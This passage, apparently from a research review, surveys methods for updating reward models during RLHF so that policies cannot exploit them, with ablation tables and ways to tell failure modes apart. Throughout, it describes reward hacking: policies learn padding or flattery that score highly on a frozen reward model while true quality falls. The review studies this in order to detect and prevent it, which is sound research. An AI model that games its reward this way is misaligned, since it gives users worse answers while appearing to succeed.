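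The main ablation compared five versions on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. When the reward model trained online without balancing, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. Balancing with either the weights or the shift alone prevented the collapse and improved the policy, and using both worked best. A second ablation used Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and its results are benchmark accuracies in per cent. Its baseline is an older reward model that learns only from whole solutions.

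| Benchmark | Older model, unbalanced | Prefix-value model, unbalanced | Prefix-value model, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.1 | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| Minerva | 10.9 | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| AMC | 14.2 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Average | 14.7 | 15.4 | 16.7 |

Unbalanced updating did less damage here. Its average of 15.4 is still above the 14.5 that the policy reached with the program's verdicts alone. One possible reason is that the Llama policy solved only about 8% of its training attempts, against 23% for Qwen, so its labels were probably more lopsided. The policy also receives the program's verdict directly, which limits the harm a bad reward model can do. Each configuration was run only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

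The Llama result shows that a fast reward model with accurate labels is not necessarily safe. If the data is badly balanced, even a fully settled reward model may be poor at evaluating solutions.

### Reference answers and deliberate mistakes

*COOPER* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also uses a program, which compares each solution with a reference answer. On a test set, 345 of the 360 answers the program accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct answers (63%), usually because it couldn't parse the others. *COOPER* therefore uses the program's acceptances to train a more flexible reward model, which takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input.

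The reward model takes one step for every policy step. For each problem, it trains on a pair of solutions. The policy wrote the better one, and the program accepted it. An assistant language model produces the worse one by rewriting that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the program must reject the result. Rejection alone is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since 28% of the answers the program rejected in the test were correct, but here the assistant has also introduced a mistake on purpose.

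They compared this method with a frozen reward model and with the program's verdicts alone. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the printed averages for Qwen don't match those scores.

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
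| Program's verdicts | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Around step 120, the frozen reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1, their maximum, while the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 58% to below 52%. With the updated reward model, scores stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Updating prevented severe overoptimisation, although adding the reward model improved on the program alone by only half a point.

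Hong and colleagues also report that the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7%. This shows that the updates did not damage the model, but not that they made it harder to exploit. A frozen model's accuracy on that benchmark would also stay constant, even while the policy was exploiting the model.

### Signals from the models themselves

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) examines whether a reward model can improve from its own scores on open-ended tasks, which have no reference answer to check against. Their method, SAVE, adds a learned anchor that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. The policy generates 16 answers, which count as good if they score above the anchor and bad if they score below it. The reward model takes one training step to move the two groups' scores further from the anchor, and the policy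 then trains on the same answers with the new scores. Early in training, only answers that score at least 1.1 points from the anchor count, but this threshold falls to zero halfway through the run.

The anchor is meant to avoid labels that reflect no real preference. In one example, two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.47 and 7.72. A method that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would teach the reward model to prefer the second. The anchor was 5.38, so SAVE treated both as good. The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

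| Training of the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4 |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.1 |
| Group's mean score in place of the learned anchor | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |

With a different 3-billion-parameter policy, SAVE reached 76.7. The gains are small, but using the group's mean lowers performance substantially. This may be because a mean cutoff always labels some answers bad, even when all of them are good. These results come from a reward model set to learn slowly relative to the policy, whose nominal learning rate was 20 times higher.

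Co-training with SAVE gave the policy a length-controlled win rate of 53.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 51.7% with a frozen reward model. A new policy trained on the finished reward model reached 54.2%, so SAVE avoided the relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues found in HalfCheetah.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, a method that also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes for each token. R2M feeds them in through a small attention module and gradually increases their influence. After the policy has trained on a batch, R2M updates only this module and the scoring head. It uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as winner and loser, and a second loss term widens the gaps between scores, which tend to shrink as the policy's answers become more alike. The following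 win rates are for an 8-billion-parameter chat policy and a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation policy.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Extra training on labelled preferences before the run | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring head updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Hidden states and updates (R2M) | 34.5% | 81.6% |

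Self-generated labels alone helped on chat but hurt on summaries. Extra training on real labels hurt summaries about as much, so the self-generated labels may not be the cause. The hidden states seem to contain useful information. Replacing them with random noise cut R2M's chat win rate to 25.4%. Over the run, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 69.2% to 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the frozen model. R2M also gave higher average scores than the frozen model, but the second loss term can raise scores by itself, so the higher scores are not evidence of better answers.

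### Old labels and newer policies

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, keep the original human labels and try to make them apply to the current policy. After each epoch of PPO, their method, DIAL, collects unlabelled answers from the policy and trains the reward model both to fit the old preferences and to make its internal representations of old and new answers hard to tell apart. A network separate from PPO's critic measures the distance between the two sets of representations.

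Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on questions that sound harmful, where the policy had to decide whether to comply or refuse. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out questions. The criterion for that task is clear and can carry over from old answers to new ones. In the answer-length example, aligning the representations could do harm. If the reward model learned to treat the longer of two answers of about 500 words like the longer of two answers of about 100 words, it would keep rewarding length after raters had begun to prefer shorter answers. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that alignment can succeed through such a shortcut.

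In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) update the policy twice and fully refit the reward model once in between. They assume that the first update improved the policy, so they train the reward model to prefer the new policy's answers to the old one's. They keep some of the reward model's original rankings in the data and discard any pair where the current reward model strongly prefers the older answer.

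After two updates, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. With a frozen reward model, it reached only 47.2% after three updates, even though that version used all the data for the policy. Over two refits, the reward model's average score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, almost entirely because its reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 95.7. Its safety score fell from 87.8 to 85.1 and then recovered. The refitted reward model was also better at training a policy from another model family.

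The assumption that newer is better fails under overoptimisation, since most of these labels would be wrong once the policy had passed the peak of its gold-score curve. The filter may not catch them, because it relies on the reward model that the policy has learned to exploit. Shi and colleagues warn of overoptimisation if the rounds continue without limit.

| Method | Correcting signal | Reward model updates |
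|---|---|---|
| Gao, Chen and colleagues | Program's verdict | With each batch of policy training |
| Hong and colleagues | Program's verdict and deliberate mistakes | One per policy step |
| Wang and colleagues | Own scores, relative to an anchor | One before each policy step |
| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | Own scores, with the policy's hidden states as input | One after policy training on each batch |
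| Wu and Choudhury | Original human labels | Once per policy epoch |
| Shi and colleagues | Order in which the policies were trained | One refit between two policy updates |

### When speed does not help

A reward model that learns from its own rankings can reinforce its mistakes. If it wrongly scores a padded answer above a concise one, training treats the padded answer as the preferred one and widens the gap between their scores. Self-training may still correct errors that vary randomly between similar answers, which could explain the gains of SAVE and R2M. But it has no direct way to correct consistent errors, which are the ones a policy can learn to exploit.

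The exploitation model from the section on singular perturbation can include this problem. Suppose the labels reveal only a share $q$ of the exploitation $e$, so that the reward model moves its penalty $r$ towards $qe$:

$$e' = e - 4r, \qquad r' = b\,(qe - r)$$

The reduced system is $e'=(1-4q)\,e$. If $q$ is below $1/4$, exploitation grows no matter how large the reward model's speed $b$ is. A negative $q$ means the labels favour the exploit. The table shows the growth rate of exploitation, and a negative rate means exploitation dies away.

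| Share revealed, $q$ | $b=2$ | $b=20$ | Limit for large $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.5$ | $-4$ | $-3$ |
| 0.5 | $-0.5$ | $-1.1$ | $-1$ |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $-0.25$ | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |

At $q=0.2$, a faster reward model only slows the growth. At $q=0$ its speed has no effect, and at $q=-0.25$ a faster one makes the problem worse, because it learns to reward each new exploit sooner. The threshold of $1/4$ comes from the invented constants, but any real reward model and policy would need labels that reveal enough of the policy's errors.

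Experiments without a separate reward model show a similar failure. In TTRL, a model answers each problem several times and treats the majority's answer as correct. *Co-RL* (2026) found that on mathematics problems, wrong majorities became stronger during training, the labels became less accurate, and performance collapsed late in the run. It instead has two different models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, label each other's training data. Both avoided the collapse and finished about 22 percentage points above TTRL on MATH-500. Neither model had access to the correct answers, so making different mistakes was apparently enough. Two models that make the same mistakes would presumably gain less.

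A small amount of independent evidence can also limit the damage from an unreliable judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how software environments respond to an agent. The reward came partly from a language model judge and partly from a rule-based check, which was included because the judge's biases could not affect it.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

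A falling benchmark score shows that something has gone wrong but gives little indication of what. A coupled reward model and policy can fail in at least four ways:

| Outcome | Reward model's scores | True quality | Reward model's accuracy on current answers | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exploitation | Rise or stay high | Stalls or falls | Falls | May hold |
| Oscillation between exploits | Rise, then drop after a correction | Rises and falls | Falls and recovers repeatedly | May hold |
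| Loss of reward-model accuracy | Stop tracking quality | Stalls or falls | Nears chance, on older answers too | May hold |
| Loss of policy diversity | Vary little between answers | Stalls or falls | Hard to measure on near-identical answers | Falls |

Steady exploitation is well documented for language models, and Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model is an especially clear case. Gao, Chen and colleagues documented reward models losing accuracy. TTRL's labels also become less accurate, which is closely related, although those labels come from votes.

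Loss of diversity is also well documented. Wolf and colleagues blamed it for policies that failed to recover after overoptimisation. *Co-RL* found shrinking reward variance and excessively long answers in two methods that reward a model based on its own outputs. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studied an extreme case, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and was rewarded for agreeing with itself. It mostly settled on the same letter for every question. In some settings, an exploration bonus strong enough to prevent this collapse was too weak to reverse it. Restoring the conditions from before a collapse may therefore not restore the policy.

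The evidence for oscillation between exploits is much weaker. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw some methods oscillate in simulated control tasks, but none of the language-model studies discussed here documents a policy that abandons one exploit for another and later returns to the first. Wang and colleagues describe SAVE as a contest in which the policy searches for the reward model's weaknesses. Cycles would be plausible in that setting, but they report none. In most of these runs, researchers refit the reward model only a few times or tracked only average scores, so they could easily have missed a cycle. The dip and recovery in Shi and colleagues' safety score is not such a cycle, because the score measures the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

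To tell the four apart, developers would need to save both the reward model and the policy at regular intervals and have independent raters compare a small sample of the current policy's answers each time. The share of these comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly measures its accuracy on the answers the policy now produces. It is useful to measure its accuracy on a fixed set of older comparisons too. If accuracy falls only on the current answers, the policy has probably shifted toward answers the reward model judges badly. If it falls on both, the updates are damaging the reward model.

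Detecting oscillation requires a further test, in which every saved reward model scores the answers of every saved policy, after recentring. Suppose a policy pads its answers, switches to flattery when the reward model begins to penalise padding, and returns to padding once the reward model stops penalising it. The reward model from the middle of the run would then score the final policy low, while the latest one would score it high. Under steady exploitation, the same exploit should keep growing instead. Tracking features such as length and flattery directly would make the pattern easier to recognise.

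Developers need to measure diversity separately, for example by counting the substantially different answers to the same prompt, because low variance in the scores can also mean that the policy solves every problem. How developers build the training data can also cause a collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* found that training failed quickly when many samples shared a long opening passage, and solved this by using only one sample from each interaction.

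Developers could also freeze the policy and continue updating the reward model from its usual signal. If the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers recovers, it was updating too slowly, and a higher update ratio or a shorter refit interval should help. If accuracy stays low, the reward model needs better labels, better-balanced data or more capacity rather than faster updates.
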